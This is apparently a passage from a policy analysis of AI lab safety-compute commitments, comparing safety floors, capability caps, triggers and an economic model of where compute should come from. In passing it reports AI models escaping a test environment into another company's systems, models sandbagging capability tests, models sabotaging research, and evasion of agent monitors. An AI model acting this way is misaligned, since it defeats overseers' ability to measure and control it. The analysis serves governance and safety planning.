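A commitment can combine the approaches. Projects that a lab publishes in full could count as safety research after a fairly light check of their purpose. Auditors could then spend their time estimating the spillover from projects the lab wants to keep secret. Everything else the lab does would still need to be classified, particularly if the commitment also caps capabilities research.

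### Research that is hard to place

Interpretability research on an unreleased model is a good test of any definition of safety compute. Safety researchers have good reason to study the newest model because the lab is about to rely on it. Suppose they discover an internal signal that makes the model give up early on long problems. The discovery would help them judge whether the model is holding back on purpose, but the training team could also use it to make the model better at mathematics. Nobody can know in advance which kind of discovery a project will produce. Under Westover and Sheffield's approach, the project would have to fit the exemption for narrow safety activities or count as capabilities. Under the publication rule, the lab could publish the findings and withhold code that exposes the architecture.

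A lab could reasonably count a project that might serve either safety or capabilities as safety research when it starts, then reclassify its chip-hours as capabilities compute if the lab uses the results to make a model more capable within, say, a year. The lab would then have to replace the missing safety compute. This rule would discourage some legitimate uses of the findings, but it's better than guessing at the outset how they will be used.

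Training on human feedback is easier to classify. A lab would use people's ratings to prepare its next model for release with or without a commitment, because customers won't pay for a model that doesn't follow their instructions. This training makes the model more useful, so it is capabilities research under Dean and Larsen's definition. Experiments on a narrower question, such as how to supervise a model when people can no longer tell good answers from bad, could count as safety research. The production run shouldn't count, even if it uses a method from those experiments, because a single large run could exhaust the whole safety budget.

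Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. Running a test doesn't make the model more capable, but a good hacking test consists of realistic tasks with automatic scoring, which is also what a lab needs to train a model to hack. Testers sometimes also train a model on the dangerous task to find out how capable someone could make it, which leaves them with a more dangerous model. These tests should count as safety work only if the lab keeps the tasks, the transcripts and any specially trained models out of its other training. They also need an exception from the publication rule, since nobody should publish detailed weapons questions along with the answers that worked.

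Testing whether a model can do harm is different from research on how to build models that won't try to. A commitment intended for alignment research should specify alignment research. Otherwise, a lab could use the whole share for tests it already has to run before each release.

Misuse classifiers screen customers' requests, so their compute depends on how many customers a lab has. In the invented disclosure, they use 4 percent of compute, about a fifth of the 19 percent that serves customers. When Dean and Larsen shift compute away from capabilities, serving customers takes 51 percent and classifiers take 11 percent, again about a fifth. Non-capabilities R&D rises from 4 percent to 11 percent. Under the broad definition, safety compute rises from 8 percent to 22 percent. Half of that 22 percent is classifier compute, most of which the lab would need anyway to serve that many more customers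 at the same level of protection.

### Monitoring and OpenAI's 20 percent

Monitoring a lab's own agents is the most important hard case during a takeoff, because it could come to use a very large amount of compute. OpenAI gave a figure for it on August 18, 2026. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and introduced new monitoring for its riskiest work.

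*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the monitoring. At that rate, if the monitored work takes up 30 percent of a lab's compute, the monitoring takes another 6 percent. Even a lab that monitored all its other work would use only a sixth of its total compute for monitoring (0.2 out of 1.2).

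Still, 6 percent is more than the 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities research in the invented disclosure, and a sixth would meet a 15 percent safety floor.

There is a decent argument for counting monitoring as safety compute. It may do more to prevent a disaster in a given month than any research project, and a lab that got no credit for monitoring might cut it to free compute for research. The AI Futures Project says some safety agendas, such as better monitoring, need a lot of compute while models are running.

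But counting monitoring towards a research floor would create bad incentives. A lab that doubled the number of agents doing capabilities research would also double the monitoring, so its safety percentage could rise because it was speeding up capabilities. And if its engineers found a way to monitor equally well with half the compute, the lab would have to add other safety work or miss its target.

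Two separate requirements would be better. A lab should have to monitor its agents as a condition of running them, to a standard that specifies how much of their activity it checks and how well. The research floor should then exclude the compute used to run the monitors, but include experiments to build better monitors and attempts to fool them. Anthropic already reports how well it oversees its agents separately from how it allocates compute, so this division wouldn't be difficult to adopt.

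The same treatment suits misuse classifiers and routine pre-release tests. All of them are safety work, and a lab should report how much compute they use. But that use grows with the business, whereas research on aligning the next generation of models doesn't happen unless somebody sets aside compute for it.

### Signs of relabelling

If a lab's safety share jumps soon after it makes a commitment, the first thing to look at is who is running the jobs. Real growth in safety research should bring new projects and more people or agents working for the safety team. If the same teams are doing the same work under new project names, the lab has probably just relabelled it.

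Several other signs are worth watching for:

- Running costs, such as classifiers and monitoring, make up most of the increase.
- Models or datasets made with safety compute later turn up in the lab's products.
- The lab asks to withhold a growing share of its safety work from publication.
- Nearly every doubtful case ends up in the safety category.
- More capabilities work reaches the lab through customers. A customer could generate training data on compute that counts as serving customers, and then sell it back. The AI Futures Project would have labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

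Capabilities research should slow down if a lab really moves compute out of it. If capabilities R&D fell from 64 to 48 percent of the lab's compute so that safety could rise from 4 to 20 percent, capabilities research would slow by about 13 percent if its pace scales with the square root of compute, and by 25 percent if it scales in proportion. Benchmarks are a crude way to check this. METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration had a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a 13 percent slowdown would be undetectable, and gains from improving agents could mask a larger one.

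Reading about actual projects is probably more informative. Dean and Larsen propose that each disclosure describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If mislabelled projects account for 10 percent of the compute in that category, the sample has a 96 percent chance of including at least one. If they account for 2 percent, the chance is about 45 percent, but it would rise quickly if the lab published a new sample every two weeks, as Dean and Larsen suggest it might. A reader still has to recognise the project as capabilities research from the lab's own description.

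A lab can also change its definition between reports. It may have good reasons, since unforeseen kinds of research will appear, but it should then publish its figures under both the old and new definitions for at least a year. OpenAI published no figures under either definition when it broadened its 2023 pledge.

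## Choosing a floor, a cap or a trigger, and how large it should be

Once the parties agree on what counts as safety compute, a drafter can decide what the commitment should change. A floor makes a lab do more safety research, while a cap makes its capabilities advance more slowly. Either can take effect immediately or only after a trigger, and either can be too weak to matter.

### One lab under each rule

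The table applies each rule to the lab in Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure. The capabilities share includes the customer traffic that the lab trains on. For simplicity, the share for classifiers and idle machines stays at 11 percent throughout.

The last column compares how much safety research the lab does per step in capabilities with how much it would do without a rule. Where a cell has two figures, the first assumes research scales with the square root of compute, and the second assumes it scales in proportion to compute.

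| Rule | Capabilities | Safety research | Customers | Pace of capabilities | Safety research per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 4% | 19% | 100% | 1× |
| 20% safety floor, taken from customers | 66% | 20% | 3% | 100% | 2.2× or 5× |
| 20% safety floor, taken from capabilities | 50% | 20% | 19% | 87% or 76% | 2.6× or 6.6× |
| 20% capabilities cap, freed compute to customers | 20% | 4% | 65% | 55% or 30% | 1.8× or 3.3× |
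| Both the floor and the cap | 20% | 20% | 49% | 55% or 30% | 4.1× or 16.5× |

The cap increases safety research per step without giving the safety team extra chips, because the team has longer to work before the next generation of models arrives. Under the square-root assumption, this increase is almost as large as the one from the floor. The two effects multiply, so a lab under both rules does far more safety research per step than under either alone.

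A cap gives people more time to review results and governments more time to pass laws, which a floor can't do however many chips it gives the safety team. But a cap doesn't protect the safety team's 4 percent, and a lab that has just lost most of its capabilities compute might move the safety team's chips to paying customers.

A cap also has to cover more than training runs. Lifland warns that if a rule delays training but allows other research, unused algorithmic improvements pile up. The lab could then make a sudden jump in capabilities at its next training run, and competitors could steal the improvements in the meantime.

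Whether a floor or a cap is a percentage of a lab's compute or a fixed quantity matters as the lab grows. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year and it cuts the share for capabilities from 66 percent to 15 percent, it will have as much capabilities compute after 13 months as it had before the cut. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on total R&D compute, which becomes more restrictive as the lab grows. A fixed floor would become a smaller share of the lab's compute, so a floor should usually be a percentage.

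### Where the proposed numbers come from

Four proposals put numbers on these rules. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested that labs use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety work, leaving 5 percent for capabilities research. In November, Dean and Larsen proposed capping capabilities compute at 15 percent. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous ptd, tied a safety floor to a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

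| Proposal | Rule | Start | Capabilities share in the example lab (now 66%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of research budgets for safety and ethical use | At once | 47%, if the R&D total stays the same |
| AI Futures Project | 70% customers, 25% published safety work | When AI fully automates software engineering | 5% |
| Dean and Larsen | At most 15% capabilities | January 2027 | 15% |
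| ptd | At least 25% safety | When AI reaches 205 points | 45–64%, depending on what customers give up |

The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues propose seems to be a judgment about the stakes, not a calculation, but it is demanding. It is more than five times the 6 percent of R&D compute that Anthropic reported for July 2026. Because it is a share of the research budget, a lab can't easily protect capabilities by cutting what it spends on serving customers. If the example lab kept capabilities R&D at 64 percent, safety would need another 32 percent. The weakness is that the proposal sets aside money, not compute, so a lab could spend much of it on salaries, or on the many things "ethical use" might cover, and leave its alignment researchers short of chips.

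The AI Futures Project offers 70 and 25 percent as examples. It reasons that labs should keep earning revenue and do much more safety research, with only a little compute left for capabilities. It would start the safety floor at 5 percent and recommends piloting a floor of 5 to 20 percent now.

The three final shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves no room for idle machines. In the example lab, 7 percent of compute is idle, so the lab couldn't meet both minimums even if it stopped all capabilities research. The shares would have to be percentages of compute in use, and auditors would need to check that machines reported as idle were really idle.

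### Testing the nuclear comparison

According to ptd, nuclear plants often spend at least 20 to 30 percent of their capital costs on safety, a range with a midpoint of 25 percent. The trigger is based on a comparison of damage. Chernobyl cost about $700 billion, while a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, ptd's candidate for the worst AI attack so far, cost $3 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model at the time, scored 169.

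To get from one figure to the other, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Five points used to correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Chernobyl did between 117 and 233 times as much damage as the hack, which is about seven or eight doublings, or 34 to 39 points. Adding those to 169 gives 203 to 208.

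The calculation depends almost entirely on that doubling rate, which ptd admits is heavily simplified. The trigger would be about 241 if danger doubled every 10 points, and about 187, close to the best current scores, if it doubled every 2.5 points. One hack is also a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because the damage depends on who used the model and what they attacked.

A bigger problem with the 25 percent figure is that nobody has a design for a safe superintelligence whose cost could be estimated. Nuclear engineers know what to buy, such as containment buildings and backup cooling, so they can estimate the cost of a plant that meets a safety standard, and safety's share of the cost follows from that standard. The closest AI equivalent of a containment building is probably monitoring and security, which a research floor should exclude. The comparison therefore shows that an industry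 can survive spending a quarter of a major cost on safety, but it is very little help in deciding how much alignment research a lab needs.

The trigger also comes late. Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in its November 11, 2026 newsletter, and on November 17 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to an Epoch AI data note from September. At that rate, the best score would reach 205 in early 2029.

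The AI Futures Project's model puts "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, at a score of 210. If scores rise by 14 points a year, a lab would have the 25 percent floor for about four months before reaching that score. But *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the project's median forecast for such AI is July 2027. To meet that date, scores would have to rise by about 54 points a year, and the last 5 points would take about five weeks.

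ptd concedes that 25 percent on the eve of such AI "seems like a bad joke" beside the tighter proposals, but thinks labs might actually agree to it and that it would set a useful precedent. That is a reasonable political argument. It would be stronger with a first step at, say, 180 points, so that the lab would have tested the arrangement before it mattered most.

### How long a cap delays takeoff

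Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation provides a rough check on this estimate.

Say that a lab's compute grows by a factor $g$ each year and that a cap cuts capabilities compute to a fraction $k$ of what it would have been. At any given level of capability, research pace scales with compute to the power $\beta$. If the lab would have reached some milestone $T$ years after the cap starts, it now takes $T'$ years, where

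$$k^{\beta}\left(g^{\beta T'} - 1\right) = g^{\beta T} - 1$$

Better AI speeds up research with or without the cap, but the equation compares the two paths at the same capability levels, so this effect cancels out. For the example lab, $k$ is 15/66, and Anthropic's spending suggests a growth factor $g$ of about 4.

| Date of the milestone without a cap | Delay if pace scales with the square root of compute | Delay if pace scales in proportion |
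|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | 5 months | 9 months |
| February 2029 | 11 months | 12 months |
| Much later | 13 months | 13 months |

A delay of a year is therefore plausible but towards the top of the range. On these assumptions the delay can't exceed 13 months, because by then the lab's growth has replaced all the compute the cap took away. Even the AI Futures Project's limits, which leave the equivalent of 10 percent for capabilities after counting spillover, would add at most 16 months. A cap is more effective when compute grows more slowly. If compute grew 2.8-fold a year, as ronbodkin assumes, a 15 percent cap could add at most 17 months.

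The two dates in the table come from ronbodkin, who adapted the AI Futures Project's model. In the original, AI rapidly gets better at judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. ronbodkin assumes that one part of this judgment, knowing whether a better test score means a better model in real use, improves only a sixth as fast. This change moves top-expert-dominating AI from June 2027, close to the project's own forecast, to February 2029. That shift is much longer than the delay from any of the caps, so a forecast of "one year" is not reliable to within a few months.

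In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to study a different rule, which makes a lab wait after training a new model before using it for AI research. In their results, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because the lab keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. A cap of 15 percent would probably delay superintelligence by more than either wait.

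elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider caps about as good as such waits, or slightly better. Ideally they would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a wait does more in the long term. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, combines the two, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it might buy "quite optimistically, a year or so".

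People disagree widely about how much an extra year would reduce the risk. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could reduce it greatly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. Dean and Larsen say the year they propose would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. The time gained from a cap on American labs alone is also limited. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped.

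### Why a constant cap buys time too early

The AI Futures Project criticises its own proposal because a constant share gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels. Its takeoff model starts the limits when AI fully automates software engineering. Time is more valuable later, when the risk of moving too fast is higher and the AI systems available to help with alignment are more capable.

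For example, suppose that without a cap, a lab would reach one milestone after six months and a much more dangerous one two months later. Under the equation above, a 15 percent cap delays the first milestone by five to nine months. But it lengthens the gap between the two milestones to only about three months, because by then AI is improving so quickly that even the slowed research advances fast.

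To stretch that gap to a year, the lab would have to cut capabilities research's share of compute again when it reached the first milestone. The share would have to fall to about 2 percent if research scales in proportion to compute, or 0.6 percent if it scales with the square root. Anyone who wants a compute cap to provide a lot of time late in a takeoff should therefore expect it to become nearly a ban on capabilities research for a while.

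A gradually falling cap is another option. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress before a takeoff and finds that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon. A constant percentage cap cuts capabilities compute once but doesn't change its growth rate afterward. If total compute grows fourfold a year, the cap would have to halve every year, from 15 percent to 7.5 and then 3.75, to limit the growth of capabilities compute to twofold. Even that may not slow progress enough in a takeoff, when most of the acceleration comes from better agents.

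An early slowdown still has some uses. Labs and auditors can practise while mistakes do little harm, and the AI Futures Project notes that more time at low capability levels can help while labs are bad at preventing theft of their models. A government that plans to slow development later may also change its mind. The project's members disagree about whether aggressive limits should start today, but all of them would pilot moderate ones.

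### When safety needs the most compute

The need for safety effort probably peaks in the middle of a takeoff. AI systems around human level would struggle to gain much power, and a lab watching for attempts would have a good chance of catching one. By the time AI is vastly more capable than people, slightly weaker systems may already have worked out how to align it. In between, AI could do enormous damage before anyone has reliable methods for controlling it.

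The middle period is also when capabilities research could most easily get ahead of safety research. Before then, neither field moves much faster than people can work, and much later, AI may be good at both. In between, AI may automate capabilities research first because it has clearer measures of success. A lab would then need to give safety a larger share of compute just to keep the two fields advancing at the same pace.

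This account is speculative because it assumes that methods developed in the middle of takeoff will carry over to stronger systems, and a new way of building AI could make them obsolete. But it gives a reason why alignment research's share of compute should rise during takeoff and might eventually fall, which neither a constant floor nor a constant cap provides for.

The extra compute should arrive before the peak, because research takes time to produce usable methods. In Gan's model, safety knowledge lowers the risk at every later stage. When the compute comes from customers, the best plan under Gan's baseline assumptions does more of the safety work early. This fits well with a floor that starts soon and rises in steps, alongside a cap that starts loose and tightens sharply at dangerous capability levels. A drafter who can get only one should probably choose the floor first, since the example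 lab could meet it without slowing down, and treat the cap as the more important goal later.

### Limits based on assessed risk

Lifland calls a rule unconditional if it applies the same limit throughout the takeoff, such as a 10 percent cap, and conditional if it applies only when, for example, AI passes a capability threshold or assessors find the risk too high. Rules that depend on risk assessments do not fix any share in advance.

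The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors the same access as a lab's employees and having each estimate the risk from the lab's operations over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and require the lab to keep the risk below a limit, for example a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A lab that caught its model trying to sabotage research would have to fix the problem or stop using the model, whereas a compute cap would let the lab continue at a slower pace.

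The 1 percent comes from an example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in AI takeover. The project supposes that risk limits could lower that chance to around 40 percent with three leading labs. If each lab ran a 1 percent risk every month, independently of the others, the total risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months. But if the limits stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the total would be 60 percent, and keeping it at 40 percent would require a monthly limit of just under 0.6 percent per lab. A monthly limit therefore needs to be paired with a limit on total risk, because a slower takeoff allows more months of risk.

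The project itself describes a risk of 1 percent a month as enormously high. The US aviation regulator's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour, and 1 percent a month works out to roughly 14,000 times that hourly rate. But the project also says that labs may find even 1 percent extremely difficult to achieve.

Nobody can currently estimate these risks to within a percentage point, and labs would put heavy pressure on the assessors. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, which is much harder with a limit that applies equally to every lab. Still, the idea has support inside the industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments and speed limits on self-improving AI among five principles for legislation.

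A risk limit would not replace a safety floor. It rewards whatever lowers risk over the next few months, such as better monitoring, and the AI Futures Project doubts that it would adequately encourage alignment research that takes longer to produce results. A risk limit might replace a cap if good enough assessors existed, but a drafter would be unwise to rely on that before anyone has tried it.

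### How a lab can game a trigger

A lab that wants to stay below a capability trigger could train its model to do badly on the relevant tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. They could briefly train a copy of the model on AI research tasks and see whether its score jumps, since a model that really lacks an ability shouldn't gain it from a little practice. AI auditors could also search the lab's records for training that taught the model to underperform.

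Delay is easier and requires no deception by the model. If a trigger counts only public models, a lab can use a stronger one internally for months without setting it off. The trigger should therefore apply to every model the lab uses for research, with tests at fixed intervals. At 54 points a year, the score would rise by more than 4 points during a month-long dispute over a result, almost the whole distance from ptd's trigger to top-expert-dominating AI.

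Triggers based on training compute have a different weakness, which is that labs can stay just below the threshold. SB 27 exempts models trained with less than $10^{25}$ operations from its limits, and Lifland and colleagues expect labs to do their research with new models just under that threshold. Algorithms are improving so quickly that such a model may be better than one trained with more compute several months earlier.

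Using several measures makes a trigger harder to game. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, is enthusiastic about including pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its initial training, before the lab teaches it how to behave. If the loss keeps improving while benchmark scores stop just short of a trigger, auditors should ask why. They should be equally suspicious if public scores level off while the lab's own researchers report growing gains from using the model, or if scores are much higher on private tests than on public ones.

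An honest lab can also miss a trigger because people disagree about whether AI has reached it. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time people agree that AI has automated software engineering, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. A commitment can reduce this problem by setting a date as well as a score. The higher safety share would start on that date unless the lab showed that its best model was still below the threshold.

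## Deciding which other use gives up the compute, and when

The example lab needs another 16 percentage points of its compute to meet a 20 percent safety floor, and it can take them from customers or from capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these sources in a model of one lab during a takeoff. In the model's starting case, the compute should come from customers, and most of it should go to safety research early. The choice of source depends on numbers that nobody knows well. The advice about timing is more robust, but a drafter should check its assumptions before using it.

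### How the model works

Let $x$ be the share of compute for capabilities research, $s$ the share for safety research and $i$ the share for customers. Every chip has exactly one use, so

$$x + s + i = 1$$

The lab's total compute, $K$, doubles every six months whatever the lab decides. A constant share is therefore a growing number of chips.

Capability, $F$, runs from 0 to 1. It starts at 0 when AI can fully automate software engineering, and reaches 1 with top-expert-dominating AI. The time in between is the takeoff. Capability advances at a pace of

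$$\text{pace} = \phi(F)\,\sqrt{xK}$$

Here $\phi(F)$ is how good a model of capability $F$ is at AI research, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. A lab's pace grows with the square root of the compute it uses, so four times the compute only doubles the pace.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, $S$. Each month it grows by

$$0.086 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{5\%}}\right)$$

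When safety gets 5 percent of compute, half of the learning comes from studying models the lab already has in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The rest grows with the square root of the safety share.

Knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

$$\text{hazard} = \left(\text{danger of the current model} + \text{danger per advance} \times \text{pace}\right) \times e^{-S}$$

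A model in use can act against its developers at any time, so the total danger grows with each month of use. Training a stronger model adds a second danger, which depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. Raising $S$ by 0.69 halves both dangers and takes about eight months at a 5 percent safety share.

Finally, customers value their services at the square root of their compute times the quality of the models, which also rises tenfold. Gan imagines a regulator who wants to minimize risk but may deprive customers of at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. Services that customers lose later because of a delay also count toward this limit. No level of capability may arrive more than a year late.

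If capabilities research stays at 50 percent and the shares never change, this budget allows a safety share of 14.8 percent. Customers get 35.2 percent of the compute instead of 45, and the value of their services falls by $1 - \sqrt{35.2/45}$, or about 11.5 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

| Number | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's worked example |
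| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | The same example |
| Risk when regulators cap each lab's risk | 40% | The same example, which Gan converts into a year-long pause |
| Longest delay allowed | 12 months | AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up |
| Capabilities, safety and customer shares | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumed, with Anthropic's reported figures as a rough guide |
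| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Assumed, and in line with Anthropic's spending from mid-2025 to mid-2026 |
| Gain in research speed and service quality | Tenfold | Assumed |
| Services customers may lose | 11.5% | Gan's choice |

The AI Futures Project gave its takeoff length and risk figures "for the sake of example" and stressed its own uncertainty. The 40 percent figure needs the most care, because Gan uses it to work out how productive safety research is.

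A 75 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39 over the takeoff, since $1 - e^{-1.39} = 0.75$, and a 40 percent risk to 0.51. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at 5 percent, would lower the total to 0.51, and solves for the rate of learning that would produce this drop. At that rate, each month of safety research at a 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

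But the AI Futures Project's 40 percent was a guess about its proposed risk limits, which could do more than a pause, such as making a lab withdraw a misaligned AI. The most important number in the model is therefore a guess about those limits rather than about a pause.

### Halving research and doubling safety

For example, a lab might halve its capabilities share from 50 to 25 percent. Compute quadruples in a year, so $\sqrt{xK}$ doubles in a year at a fixed share. By month $t$, a lab that stays at 50 percent has put in total research effort proportional to $2^{t/12} - 1$, which is 1.83 at month 18.

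The slower lab works at $1/\sqrt{2}$ of that rate, or 71 percent. Better models speed it up just as much at each level of capability, so it needs the same total effort, and it gets there when

$$2^{t/12} - 1 = 1.83 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.59$$

This gives $t = 22.1$ months, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute didn't grow, the delay would be 7.5 months.

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent raises the bracket in the learning formula from 1 to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2} = 1.21$, so the lab learns about a fifth faster. After 18 months it has 1.87 units of safety knowledge instead of 1.55, which lowers the hazard at the end of the takeoff by about 27 percent. Even a lab that gave all its compute to safety research would learn only 2.7 times as fast as one that gave 5 percent.

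### Customers or capabilities research

In the starting case, a point of compute moved to safety removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers. The safety team gets the same chips either way, but taking them from customers reduces service and leaves capabilities on schedule, while taking them from capabilities research delays every later model. That delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the dangerous models appear. The lab also spends longer with each model, which adds some danger, but the extra time for learning matters about five times as much.

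Customers also lose something in this case, because they wait longer for better models and for the takeoff to end. When it ends, Gan's lab stops doing capabilities research, which frees a lot of chips. If all of these can serve customers, the customers' share rises from 35 to 95 percent, so any delay postpones a very valuable increase. If none of them can, because the lab built them for training, the customers' share only returns to 45 percent.

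The table shows what happens when a lab that already gives 14.8 percent to safety moves one more point there.

| | From customers | From capabilities, if all freed chips can serve customers later | From capabilities, if none can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to the end of the takeoff | None | 0.11 months | 0.11 months |
| Customer services lost | 1.26% | 2.11% | 1.18% |
| Hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
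| Hazard removed per 1% of services | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.035 |

Since a point from capabilities research removes 25 percent more hazard, taking it is worthwhile if it reduces services by no more than 1.57 percent. The later arrival of better models reduces them by 0.95 percent, so the choice breaks even when postponing the jump reduces them by another 0.62 percent. That happens if the jump raises the value of customers' services by 34 percent. Because value is proportional to the square root of compute, the customers' share after such a jump would be $35.2\% \times 1.343^2$, or 63.5 percent.

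Gan's threshold is 63.5 percent of the lab's compute. If customers will be able to use more than that once the takeoff ends, taking safety compute from them now sacrifices less than taking it from capabilities research. Otherwise, capabilities research should contribute too.

Taking compute from customers does more harm as the safety share grows, because each point matters more when they have fewer left. In the starting case, taking it from capabilities research does less harm once customers are down to 22 percent and safety is up to 28, even if all the freed chips can serve customers later. A 20 percent floor for safety could therefore come entirely from customers. A 25 percent floor would be close to the 28 percent limit, and a one-third floor would exceed it.

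The next table gives the risk of catastrophe under the best plans Gan found when the shares could change up to eleven times during the takeoff.

| Services customers may lose | Only customers pay | Capabilities may pay too, all freed chips usable | Capabilities may pay too, none usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

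With the small budget, taking the compute from capabilities research rather than another use lowers the risk by less than a percentage point. Where the compute comes from matters much more for a large commitment.

### Why the answer can flip

The threshold is very sensitive to how much of its compute a lab uses for capabilities research. If the share is 65 percent instead of 50, losing one percentage point causes less delay because it is a smaller part of the research compute. Customers also start with fewer chips, so losing a point hurts them more. The threshold therefore rises to 97 percent. Customers can never get more than 95 percent, because safety research keeps its 5, so taking compute from capabilities research does less harm whatever happens to the freed chips. This becomes true when capabilities research's share reaches 64 percent.

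Gan takes Anthropic's accounts as a sign that real labs may be past this point. At least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, compared with at least 62 percent in 2025. Demand already exceeds supply, so Gan infers that the company values using a chip for research more than the revenue the chip would earn from customers, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. In that case, a regulator who also counted the risk of catastrophe would reduce research before rationing customers further.

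That inference is reasonable, but the 73 percent includes more than capabilities research. Subtracting about 4 points for safety leaves 69. If free users, safeguards and idle machines use more than 5 of those points, the capabilities share falls below 64 percent. In Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure, safeguards and idle machines alone use 11. Gan also lists estimates that put research and development at about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, one above 64 percent and one below.

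Evidence on prices also favours taking the compute from capabilities research. The square root in Gan's model implies that doubling customers' compute makes an extra unit worth 29 percent less to them. Gan cites estimates of how demand for AI responds to price in the short run, which imply a fall of nearly half. The harm from rationing customers would then rise very quickly as they lost compute, and the threshold would be far above 100 percent. The long-run effect is probably milder, because customers can adapt more over several years.

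The answer could shift the other way if research responds more strongly to compute than Gan assumes. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, but if agents do all the research, the pace is closer to proportional to compute. With a proportional pace, the threshold is 41 percent, and customers should give up the compute even if they can't use any of the freed chips.

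Gan changes these assumptions one at a time, but a lab late in a takeoff might well have both a large research share and agents doing all the work. Using both a 70 percent research share and a proportional pace in Gan's equations gives a threshold of roughly two-thirds, close to its original value. The choice of where to take the compute from would again depend on how many of the freed chips could serve customers, so a drafter could reasonably ask a lab for that figure before choosing.

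### Why safety compute should come early

Timing matters more than the source of the compute when the budget is small. With the 11.5 percent budget and customers giving up the compute, a constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers the risk from 75 to 57.7 percent. If the lab instead gives safety 26 percent of compute for about the first 12 months and 5 percent for the last six, the risk falls to 52.1 percent with the same loss to customers. The best plan Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety, reduces that share in steps to 5 percent by about month 15, and lowers the risk to 51 percent.

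Early compute does more to protect the lab, even though three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Knowledge that a lab gains in month 2 protects it against everything that follows, while knowledge from month 17 comes too late for most of the danger. By the end, the hazard is so high that another month at the same level would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers also lose less service when the lab diverts compute early. The lab has an eighth as much compute at the start as at the end, and its models are worse, so a percentage point of its compute provides much less service.

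Some of this advantage comes from a questionable assumption. In the model, safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. A lab learns as much from 5 percent of a million chips as from 5 percent of eight million, so learning early takes fewer chips almost by definition. This fits badly with the experiments on automated alignment research, where more compute allowed more attempts. Gan also tries a version in which the compute-intensive half of safety research grows with the square root of the lab's total compute. In that version, growth in compute no longer favours starting early, but the other reasons still do, so safety compute should still fall relative to customers' compute, though more slowly.

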